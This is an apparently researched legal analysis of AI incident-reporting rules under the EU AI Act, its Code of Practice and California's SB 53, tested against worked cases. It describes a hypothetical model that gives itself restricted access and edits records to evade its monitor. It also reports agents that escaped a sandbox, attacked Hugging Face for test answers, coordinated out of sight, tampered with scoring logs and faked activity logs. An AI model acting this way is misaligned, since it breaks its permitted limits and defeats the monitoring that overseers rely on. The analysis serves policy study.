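Under the Commission's test, the answer depends on how the harm is described. If the harm is a chemical attack by this group, there was an 80% chance that it would have happened without the model. But if the harm is the injuries to these 60 people, the model was almost certainly necessary, because an attack a week later would have injured a different crowd. The draft's phrase "in its concrete form" supports the narrower description, but it is unclear how narrowly the harm should be described. The result would be the same with 40 victims, because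 one serious injury meets the EU threshold.

A contribution test avoids this problem. The group used the model's advice to make the weapon, and the advice got them past a step they had failed to complete, so its contribution was more than trivial. SB 53's exclusion for public information does not help the developer, because a chemist in a private home is not a publicly accessible source.

Under SB 53, the developer could also argue that the injuries did not result from its model, since the chemist would probably have solved the problem without it. A reportable catastrophe is harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and "resulting from" is close to the words that the U.S. Supreme Court read as a but-for test in the heroin case. If the argument were right, the developer would have to report only contributions that were necessary to the harm, and the looser "material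 contribution" standard in the definition would have little effect on incident reports. Courts usually avoid readings that deprive a phrase of its effect, so the argument will probably fail, but it leaves the verdict uncertain.

With 40 victims, the attack falls below California's harm threshold, so the causal question hardly matters there. The developer would have to report it only under the wider reading, on the grounds that an attack in a crowded station could foreseeably have injured more people. Early on, the developer may not know whether the attack meets the threshold, because hospitals take time to establish how many injuries are serious.

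Reports of help that the attackers did not need are still useful to a regulator. The authority would learn that the model can solve this step and that its safeguards did not stop it. Both facts matter even if this group's chemist could have solved the step without the model, because the next group may have no chemist. A defender of the but-for test would object that these laws are about the risk that AI adds, and that reports of replaceable help make it harder to see which models are dangerous.

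The objection about too many reports is also weak for attacks on this scale, because they are rare. It is stronger under the EU's threshold, where a single injury is enough and millions of people use the same models. Combining a loose causal test with a high harm threshold, as SB 53 seems to do, therefore makes some sense. The Code combines a loose test with a low threshold, but it applies to only a few companies.

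The website case has almost the same facts as the chemist case but a different result in California. The attacker had no chemist, but an old hobbyist forum contained the model's answer in nearly the same words. SB 53's exclusion applies because the information was publicly accessible, even if he had never heard of the forum. Neither Article 3(49) nor the Code has such an exclusion. Under the Commission's test, one would have to estimate whether he would have found the page. A determined attacker would probably have found it within a month, which raises the same difficulty as in the chemist case, that a later attack would have had other victims.

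The exclusion requires a source "other than a foundation model", which could become harder to apply as people post more AI-written text online. If someone had asked a chatbot the same question a year earlier and posted the answer on the forum, the developer would argue that the source is now a website. The Attorney General could reply that the information still came from a foundation model, and that a developer should not be excused for every later repetition because one answer leaked. The wording allows either view, but the developer's fits the word "accessible" better because the attacker could have read the page without using AI.

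### Thefts and deceptions without a victim

The theft of the weights is the clearest example of a worrying event that neither law covers, because nobody was hurt. It is unclear whether the Code covers it, because the Code's list of reportable breaches conflicts with its glossary.

A theft of weights probably does not count as the loss of more than $1 billion in property either. A leading model may well be worth that much, and SB 53 covers intangible property, but the loss must arise from an incident in which a frontier model does something on the list, and here only the thieves acted. The argument would be stronger if the model had copied itself out of the company's servers, because evading its developer's control is on the list. Even then, the developer would still have its copy, so it is unclear whether it would have lost any property.

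In the deception case, a model writes software inside the company that developed it while a monitoring program checks what it does. The model gives itself access to a restricted server and edits the record so that the program does not detect this. Two days later an engineer finds the change. The model has damaged nothing, and nobody set up a test to provoke the behavior.

SB 53 is the only one of the three that might require a report, because its deception category doesn't require harm. The developer must report if the model acted in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer might argue that hiding one unauthorized login has very little to do with 50 deaths. But its confidence in the model's safety depended on the monitoring program, which the model has shown it can defeat.

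A hypothetical example helps show why this is doubtful. Suppose the developer had estimated that the program would miss 1 in 100 dangerous acts and, after the discovery, revises this to 20 in 100. If it had put the yearly chance of an undetected catastrophe at one in ten million, it should now put it at one in 500,000, which is 20 times as high but still tiny. SB 53 does not specify whether "materially increased" refers to the ratio or to the absolute change. The ratio seems more useful for a warning system, since absolute estimates of such rare events are little better than guesses.

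Outsiders may not learn how developers resolve this doubt, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in January 2027. Large developers must also periodically send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the state might still learn of an unreported deception.

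The EU definition of deception is broader but has less effect on reporting. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) counts as deception any model behavior that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including deliberately performing badly in an evaluation. However, the Code does not list deception among the events to report, and it is at most a near miss. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) likewise places real misbehavior by OpenAI's models below the AI Act's reporting threshold.

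The AI Office might still learn of the deception through an update to the company's safety framework. The company has promised to reassess the framework if the deception gives it good reason to doubt that the framework is adequate. It must then send the AI Office any update, with a list of changes, within five business days of approving it. But the company decides whether its doubts are serious enough to require a reassessment, and an update may describe a new safeguard without mentioning the deception that prompted it.

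SB 53 covers more here because it can apply before any harm occurs, not because of its causal wording. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes "materially contribute," but since there is no harm to trace to the model, the developer only has to forecast the model's contribution. The AI Act would exclude this case however loose its causal wording, because no harm has occurred.

### Exchanging the causal words and the harm thresholds

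Exchanging only the main causal phrases of Article 3(49) and SB 53 would isolate the effect of that wording. Article 3(49) would cover an incident that "materially contributes" to any of its four harms. SB 53 would cover the risk that a model "directly or indirectly leads to" mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, under the Commission's but-for test. It would keep its list of conduct and its exclusion for public information.

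Five of the 20 verdicts change:

- *Article 3(49):* the suicide, the website attack and both versions of the chemical attack go from doubtful to probable, because the provider no longer has to work out what would have happened without the model.
- *SB 53:* the chemical attack with 60 victims goes from probable to doubtful, because the developer now does have to work that out.

None of the five changes takes a verdict from "yes" or "probably" to "no" or "probably not", or the other way around. If the exclusion for public information moved with the causal words, there would be a sixth change, with the website attack becoming doubtful under SB 53.

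Now restore the causal words and exchange the harm thresholds. Article 3(49) would require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, while any of the EU's four harms would be enough for a catastrophic risk under SB 53. This time eight verdicts change:

- *Article 3(49):* it would no longer cover the misread scan, the biased recruitment system or the $20 million break-in. The suicide and the attack with 40 victims would go from doubtful to no.
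- *SB 53:* it would cover the $20 million break-in and probably the attack with 40 victims. The deception would go from doubtful to probable, since the developer would have to see an increased risk of only one serious injury.

Five of these eight changes are reversals. SB 53's list of conduct would still exclude the misread scan, the recruitment system and, probably, the suicide. If that list moved to the AI Act along with the threshold, 11 verdicts would change.

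The results also depend on how strictly EU authorities apply the but-for test. A strict authority might consider only whether the group or the man would eventually have carried out such an attack, even against different victims. The chemist and the forum would then rule out causation, and the doubtful EU verdicts on those attacks would become "no". At the other extreme, an authority might follow device law and accept any contribution that is more than trivial. The EU verdicts on the attacks and the suicide would then become "probably", and swapping the causal words would change nothing.

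| EU reading of "leads to" | Exchanging the causal words | Exchanging the harm thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test as drafted | 5 changes, none a reversal | 8 changes, 5 of them reversals |
| Strict but-for test | 5 changes, 4 of them reversals | 7 changes, 5 of them reversals |
| Any more than trivial contribution | No changes | 8 changes, 7 of them reversals |

In these cases, the harm thresholds matter more than the causal words under every reading, though only slightly more under the strict test. How authorities interpret "leads to" also matters more than the difference in wording. Swapping the two statutes' causal words changes five verdicts or none, depending on which test the authorities choose.

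The choice of cases also affects the count. A list of attackers who had other sources of help would make the causal wording look decisive, while a list of medical errors and biased software would make it look irrelevant. The wording matters when the harm is large enough for the law to apply and the AI's help was replaceable. Under SB 53, only one case in ten met both conditions, but that case was the chemical attack with 60 victims, the kind of event California wrote the law to cover.

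## 2025 to 2026: How each standard shapes testing before release

Both causal standards affect testing before release, though neither is a rule about testing. The EU's "directly or indirectly" standard applies only once a harm has happened, and providers' testing duties come from other parts of the AI Act, which use the concept of systemic risk. The standard affects testing only because signatories of the Code of Practice must use what they learn from incidents in their risk assessments. "Materially contribute" affects testing more directly because it is part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which governs both incident reports and the assessments that large developers summarize when they release a model.

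### The EU's testing duties

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Article 55(1)(b) requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks. Neither prescribes a particular test. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the details for its signatories, who must complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market.

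Suppose a company's new model might help a group like the one in the nerve agent example. The company first lists the systemic risks the model could pose, which must include four that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It then writes scenarios for each risk, such as a group with basic training asking for help with one step. It gathers information about past attacks and what other models can do. It also tests the model, and its testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous answers as the attackers in the scenario.

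Next, the company models how the answer could lead to the harm and estimates the harm's probability and severity. Suppose 10 such groups try each year, 5% would succeed without the model and 6% with it, and each successful attack kills or injures 60 people. The model would then add an average of one attack every ten years and six victims a year. Testing the model can't show how many groups will try. The Code doesn't require this arithmetic and also allows a qualitative estimate such as "moderate".

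The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it writes itself, with a safety margin for mistakes such as tests that missed some of the model's abilities. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than a model already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. After release, the company keeps monitoring the model through sources such as user feedback and known malware.

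### How incidents change the tests

Under Commitment 9, signatories must investigate the causes of serious incidents to improve their risk assessments. After the hospital attack, for instance, the company could test its filter with messages like the one that got past it. The company must also use what it learned when it next lists the model's risks and estimates their probability.

A serious incident or near miss can require a completely new assessment if it gives the company good reason to doubt its justification for releasing the model. An incident in which a rival's similar model helped the attacker could be enough. The Code requires the new assessment within "a reasonable amount of time" but sets no fixed deadline.

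The reading of "directly or indirectly" therefore has some effect on later tests. If a company reports only harms that would not have happened without its model, it may never investigate an attack in which the attacker had another source of help. Its testers would then miss any safeguard failure in that attack. Monitoring and the rules on near misses could still reveal the failure, but they leave the company more discretion.

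Incidents have changed at least one recent risk assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk due to misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. It does not attribute the change to Commitment 9, and a careful developer might have made the same change without any legal duty.

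### Harms that companies must report but need not test for

The definition of systemic risk is narrower than the list of harms in Article 3(49) because it sets three conditions that a serious incident does not have to meet. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

For example, a clinic uses a general-purpose model to translate a prescription. The model turns 5 milligrams into 50, and the patient dies. A signatory would have to report the death, but it might never have had to test for such an error. Mistranslation is not specific to the most advanced models, since weaker models probably make more of these mistakes. The Code names unreliability as a possible source of systemic risk, so the company should consider it, but the company could reasonably conclude that the risk of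 mistranslation is not systemic.

The suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot is a harder case. The Code lists public mental health as an example of a risk to consider, and a chatbot with millions of users could affect many of them in the same way. But the provider could reply that a much weaker chatbot might also have agreed with the man's reasons for wanting to die. The specified risk of harmful manipulation would not clearly cover his case either, because it concerns manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Anthropic's system card includes tests on suicide and self-harm, so companies sometimes test for such harms whether or not they count as systemic.

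This gap is defensible because no company can test for every error that might hurt one person. Incident reports can show which errors happen in practice. If a model gave dozens of clinics wrong doses, its provider would have to consider those incidents when it next listed the model's risks. The provider might still decide that the risk was not specific to advanced models, so even repeated reports would not guarantee a new test.

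Systemic risk is also broader than Article 3(49). It requires no actual harm, and it covers effects on society as a whole, such as damage to democratic processes, that may not fit any of the article's four harms. A provider may therefore have to test for a manipulation campaign that would never become a reportable incident.

### What SB 53 requires before release

SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA) requires each large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it assesses whether a model has reached them, and how it uses outside testers. When the developer releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send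 the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models.

Much of the act's force comes from requiring developers to follow their own frameworks. It does not name any tests, require state-of-the-art methods as the Code does, or forbid the release of a model that crosses a threshold. A developer that promises not to release a model that can design nerve agents violates the act if it breaks that promise. A developer that promises only to "take the results into account" has much more freedom.

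Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that California and New York law already require developers to test their models and publish a summary. This is nearly true of large developers in California, who must publish assessment results and would find that hard to do without testing their models. But California's act lets them choose the tests, and New York's amended law does not take effect until January 2027.

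Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. They must still report critical safety incidents, so they may have to report a harm they never had to test for. This gap is smaller for large developers. They would have to report one death after a loss of control, but their frameworks need to address only risks of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The difference should rarely matter, because testing whether a model can escape its developer's control is much the same however many people it might hurt.

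### Choosing what to compare the model with

To tell whether a model would "materially contribute" to an attack, a developer needs to know what attackers could do without the model, not just that the model knows some chemistry. The usual test is an uplift study, in which some volunteers attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without.

The exclusion for public information does not treat other foundation models as public sources, so the volunteers without the model should have textbooks and a search engine, but not other chatbots. Many search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so the testers would have to block those answers too.

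A model's measured uplift can depend heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose 10 of every 100 volunteers complete a task with textbooks and a search engine, 18 do so if they also have a competitor's existing chatbot, and 20 if they have the new model instead. The new model's uplift is 10 percentage points over public sources, but only 2 over the existing chatbot. SB 53's exclusion supports using the larger figure. A developer that reads "materially contribute" as requiring a necessary contribution might prefer the smaller one, since its customers could have used the competitor's chatbot.

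The choice of baseline also affects how large the study has to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 20% at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers need about 200 volunteers in each group. To detect the difference between 18% and 20%, they need about 6,000 in each group. A developer that used a rival chatbot as its baseline would probably find no significant uplift because its study was too small.

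An uplift study measures whether people succeed, but the exclusion depends on whether the information was public, even if the volunteers without the model overlooked it. Even a good study therefore only partly resolves the legal question, so testers should also record which answers helped and check whether the information in them was already public.

The exclusion applies only to information, so it has little effect on tests of what a model does by itself, such as breaking into a network. A developer can directly measure how often the model succeeds. Unlike SB 53, the Code covers models that make large-scale cyberattacks easier for human criminals, so its signatories have more reason to compare how people perform with and without AI in cybersecurity too.

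The Code does not prescribe a baseline for its specified risks. It refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, but does not specify whether it means the barriers that existed before AI or those that remain now that many chatbots are available. However, its security measures do not apply to a model if anyone can download a more capable one. This resembles a but-for test, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

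Developers' own policies have used several baselines. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares their capability thresholds. Some refer to "uplift" and others to whether a model would "uniquely enable" a harm. Meta uses "uniquely enable", which is close to a but-for test because a model does not uniquely enable something that another tool also makes possible. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. For the development of new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

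A fixed baseline date helps developers notice small gains that add up. If they compared each model only with the one before it, ten successive gains of 2 percentage points would total 20 points without any single gain looking alarming. SB 53's baseline does not rise with each new model, unless AI-written text that people post online counts as a public source.

### One test program for both laws

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic calls this plan its Frontier Compliance Framework. According to the September 2026 system card, the framework also covers the EU Code. Anthropic therefore seems to use one test program for both laws, though it keeps a separate voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

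| Risk | Code of Practice | SB 53 | Anthropic's compliance framework | Anthropic's voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help | Yes | Chemical and biological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, if large-scale and sophisticated | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No separate threshold |
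| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | No | Yes, by September 2026 | No threshold |

Anthropic's weapons tests come close to the comparison SB 53 calls for. Experts worked with Mythos 5.1 on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches, which roughly matches SB 53's exclusion for public information. A score of 3 meant expert-level guidance, close to the "expert-level assistance" in the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

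Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Depending on which rating was right, the model could meet SB 53's definition or provide nothing beyond public information. The biology experts' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Anthropic still applied its protections against known weapons because it could not confidently rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold.

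These scores are opinions, not measurements, of what people could do without the model. In another exercise, five teams of biologists and AI specialists used the model to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it. No team attempted the task without the model, so the exercise could not show whether those seven were right. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods, but none of the human-run tests it reports in the card included a group without AI.

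Automated tests measure causation even less directly. On a set of virology problems with images, the model scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. This shows that the model can answer questions that experts often get wrong, but not how many more people could make a weapon with its help.

### Different harm thresholds, the same tests

The system card defines Anthropic's weapons thresholds by what a model can do, not by how many people could die. A model crosses the first threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The second threshold is about replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic uses the same definitions in its compliance framework and its voluntary policy.

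Yet Anthropic's voluntary policy has a much higher harm threshold than SB 53. It uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats, and its threshold for new weapons covers events at least as bad as COVID-19. According to a footnote, Anthropic covers the statutory thresholds in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's 2025 framework also set a high threshold, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

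The same test can sometimes serve both purposes. If a model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, a developer doesn't need another test to conclude that more than 50 people might die. The difference matters more for weaker models. A model that helps with only one step might never enable a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, but it could still materially contribute to 60 deaths in a train station. A developer that tests only for the larger disaster could miss this risk.

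### Did the laws change what developers test?

Much of the testing started before either law applied. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that every policy it studied in August 2024 used capability thresholds, for example for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. That was eleven months before the final Code and more than a year before SB 53. By December 2025, twelve companies had such policies.

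The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the Code with policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five policy versions predate Governor Newsom's signing of SB 53, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's also predate the final Code. In SB 53's findings, the legislature described such frameworks as an existing industry practice but added that some companies' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient.

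When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it said that much of the content came from practices it had followed for years. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released shortly before SB 53 took effect, already covered safeguards, sabotage and whether the model could tell that it was being tested. The presence of these tests in the later card therefore does not show that California's law created them. The comparison is less useful for judging the EU's effect, because Article 55 had already applied for several months when Opus 4.5 came out.

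Anthropic's treatment of harmful manipulation is the best evidence that a law may have changed the tests. The Code requires signatories to assess this risk, while SB 53 and Anthropic's voluntary policy have no threshold for it. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement did not list it among the risks covered by the compliance framework, but by September 2026 the framework had two tiers for it. To reach the higher tier, a model must be able to run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and also to win people's trust and change their beliefs without their noticing.

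Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training on two simulated social media campaigns, one to discourage voting and one to inflame political divisions. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, up from 24 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. These scores fell within the range for the higher tier, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated people. The caution about simulated people is reasonable, but the Code requires a safety margin for uncertain tests. It also requires each specified risk to have at least one tier that the model has not reached, so if Anthropic had concluded that the model met the higher of its two tiers, it would have needed to define a third.

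The timing does not prove that the Code led Anthropic to run these tests. The company might have added them anyway as its models became more persuasive, or the December announcement might have left out part of the framework. Google DeepMind also added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the final Code, but it had studied the subject for years.

The laws have had a clearer effect on companies' documents and on whether companies can drop their commitments. METR (2025) published a sample framework for a hypothetical developer that draws mainly on the Code. A later version marks the parts derived from SB 53. A company could use such a document to describe its existing tests without adding any. Anthropic argues that SB 53 at least stops developers from quietly abandoning their commitments when competition increases. SB 53 may also have changed how companies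 assess their internal use of AI, but outsiders cannot easily check because the summaries companies send to the state are confidential.

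## July to November 2026: The first AI break-ins under both standards

In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to do either. They reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test, according to OpenAI's account in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

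Hugging Face shut the intrusion down without knowing who was behind it. It disclosed the attack on July 16 and had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. The intrusion involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

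Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR over six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not authorized. About 1,200 agents were involved between July 7 and 13, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that 700 of them joined the attack.

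*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the damage as limited monetary harm with no physical injury. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

### Why California required no report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Snow was clearly right about three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, because each requires a harm that did not occur.

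| Kind of incident | Did the AI cause the event? | Was there enough harm? | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model's weights | No known access to a frontier model's weights | No, nobody was injured | No |
| Catastrophe | Yes | No, far below the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | No, nobody was injured | No |
| Deception of the developer | No past harm to trace | None required | Doubtful |

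The catastrophe category shows most clearly that causation was not the obstacle, since the attack fell outside it because the losses were far below $1 billion. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is on SB 53's list of dangerous conduct, and the agents "materially contributed" to this one on any reading of the phrase. Their part was more than trivial, the attack would not have happened without them, and no other cause was more important. The exclusion for public information does not apply to an attack that agents carry out themselves.

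Under the wider reading of this category, a smaller harm counts if it comes from a risk that could foreseeably have ended in catastrophe. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so a worse intrusion might have spread to them. That possibility alone is a weak basis for a report, and California's officials do not seem to have adopted the wider reading.

Agents that leave their sandbox and attack another company's computers fit any sensible definition of loss of control. Yet the attack by hundreds of agents on a company did not have to be reported, though it would have if it had injured one person.

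The deception category is harder, partly because it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the text supports them, because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking within a sandbox, not deception of OpenAI.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, so it was unclear whether they had deceived anyone. METR's investigation supplied much of the missing evidence on August 26, 16 days after Snow testified. Greenblatt describes how agents tried to trick the program that scored the test, including by trying to tamper with logs. According to Mission Local, agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying the records that a developer uses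 to check its models probably subverts controls, although cheating on a test does not necessarily do so.

The remaining requirement is "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet. They argue that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that an attack that did so little damage falls far short of mass casualties. OpenAI could add that the agents seem to have acted only to do well on a test.

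However, there is a case for increased risk regardless of the damage at Hugging Face. Citing a talk that OpenAI staff gave in August, Küsters reports in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the company's monitoring did not detect the agents' coordination. An unrelated outage revealed it about two months later. A developer that had expected to notice such behavior within a day should now think it more likely that something worse could go unnoticed. If "materially increased" refers to the ratio between the new estimate and the old one, this change could easily qualify. A cautious developer would therefore have sent California a report, though a court might well excuse one that did not.

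The phrase "materially contribute" mattered only here, and only in forecasting how much the deception had changed the risk of a disaster.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a good answer for an ordinary theft of an AI company's customer records, but it is less convincing when the company's own models carry out the attack. The New York and Illinois laws use the same four categories, so they would have produced the same result for this break-in if they had been in force.

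### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the incident was reportable under the AI Act. Küsters, of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, thinks it probably was not. The disagreement still matters because a company that reports voluntarily can stop doing so.

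Küsters relies on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market. He describes the model as unreleased and the evaluation as internal. He also points out that the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models on the market. On this view, the most capable models are exempt while developers run their most dangerous tests.

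The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the accidental escape does not fit well within the Act's definition of such testing, even though the agents attacked a real company. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data, and OpenAI did not plan a trial on Hugging Face's servers.

A better answer is that the unreleased model did not act alone. OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, says that Sol is available in Europe and that its provider has reporting duties under the Act. If Sol was already on the EU market in early July, testing it was not testing before release. OpenAI might reply that the version it tested lacked the usual safety filters and was not one customers could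 buy. That reply is weak if the filters are separate programs, because the underlying model would be the same.

The causal standard could become decisive at this point. If the Act covers Sol but not the unreleased model, the harm counts only if it can be linked to Sol. Suppose OpenAI could replay the attack 100 times. With both models, the agents get into Hugging Face every time. With only the unreleased model, they get in 90 times. The chance that Sol made the difference in July is then at least:

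(100 − 90) / 100 = 10%

Sol would probably not count as a cause under the but-for test in the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems. Under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, the provider reports if its model's "involvement" led to the harm. Sol was plainly involved, because agents built on it joined the attack, and it would also count as a contributor under a contribution test. OpenAI has not published an estimate of what either model could have done alone, so nobody outside the company can apply the but-for test with confidence.

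The Act's wording also gives some support for covering the unreleased model. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. The first recital of the safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) similarly refers to development before and after a model reaches the market. Recital 97 of the Act addresses models that a provider uses only internally, and adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But a recital cannot override an article, and duties covering the past development of a released model do not necessarily apply to an unreleased one.

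The Commission has not settled whether internal use of a model, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing, counts as placing it on the market. It told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that such use might count and that it plans to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this is "not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the exemption should not leave an experimental agent outside the law once it starts operating in the real world. Uuk's position makes sense as policy, but interpreting the Act this way requires a point at which an activity no longer counts as testing, and the Act does not define one.

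### Which of the four harms occurred?

Even if the Act covered both models, the break-in had to be reported only if it caused one of the four harms in Article 3(49). The causal link would have been easy to establish, because agents that attack a company's computers cause the resulting harm directly, without a doctor, employer or criminal making a decision in between.

Nobody died or suffered a known injury. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but it is not obviously critical infrastructure. Its staff contained the disruption within days, so the disruption was not irreversible.

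If the agents reached personal data, there may have been a breach of fundamental rights, because the EU's Charter makes the protection of such data a right. That would depend on whether somebody had infringed an EU obligation that protects it, such as the duty to process personal data lawfully. An infringement affecting a few users would satisfy a literal reading of Article 3(49), but not the draft guidance's large-scale requirement. One cannot resolve this without knowing what data the agents reached.

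The break-in might also count as serious harm to property. The agents compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its live service. Suppose the affected servers cost €4 million. Damage worth €200,000 would reach the draft guidance's 5% minimum. But if engineers had spent €300,000 worth of working time changing passwords and checking files, the servers might have lost no value, and the draft does not clearly treat such costs as damage to property.

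On the published facts, the break-in was probably not a serious incident under Article 3(49) alone, though a large exposure of personal data would change that. As in California, the obstacle to classifying it as one is the harm threshold rather than the causal standard, but the EU threshold is much lower.

The Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the facts better. Under the wider reading, a breach can qualify without any of the four harms. A multi-day attack on another company's live systems would then surely qualify, and OpenAI would have had five days to report it. Under the narrower reading, OpenAI probably did not have to report the attack.

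OpenAI seems to have met the five-day deadline, whether or not it applied. A Commission official told reporters on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. OpenAI must therefore have informed the Commission by July 21. Hugging Face did not know the attacker's identity on July 16. If OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on that day or later, its notice arrived within five days. The reporting duty already applied, although the AI Office could not yet enforce it.

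### Two incidents without a formal report

According to Euractiv, OpenAI did not report two other incidents, which makes its report on Hugging Face weaker evidence of a legal duty. In one, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, independent security researchers alleged that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and had tried to exploit a flaw in it. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation.

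A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That is plausible, but OpenAI may instead be reporting its most serious or most public incident without deciding exactly what the law requires.

Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the German website incident. Hennis wrote on September 8 that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about it, and argued that the company might not have been required to. Ten days later, Euractiv reported that OpenAI had filed a report on Hugging Face but not on the website. Euractiv's account is more convincing because it distinguishes the three incidents, which Hennis may have confused.

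Hennis's legal argument does not depend on whether OpenAI filed that report. He notes that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and agents filling a dormant wiki with messages did not seriously harm property. The same reasoning applies even more clearly to RubyGems if the agents only tried to exploit the flaw. A failed attempt is at most a near miss, which the Code does not require signatories to report.

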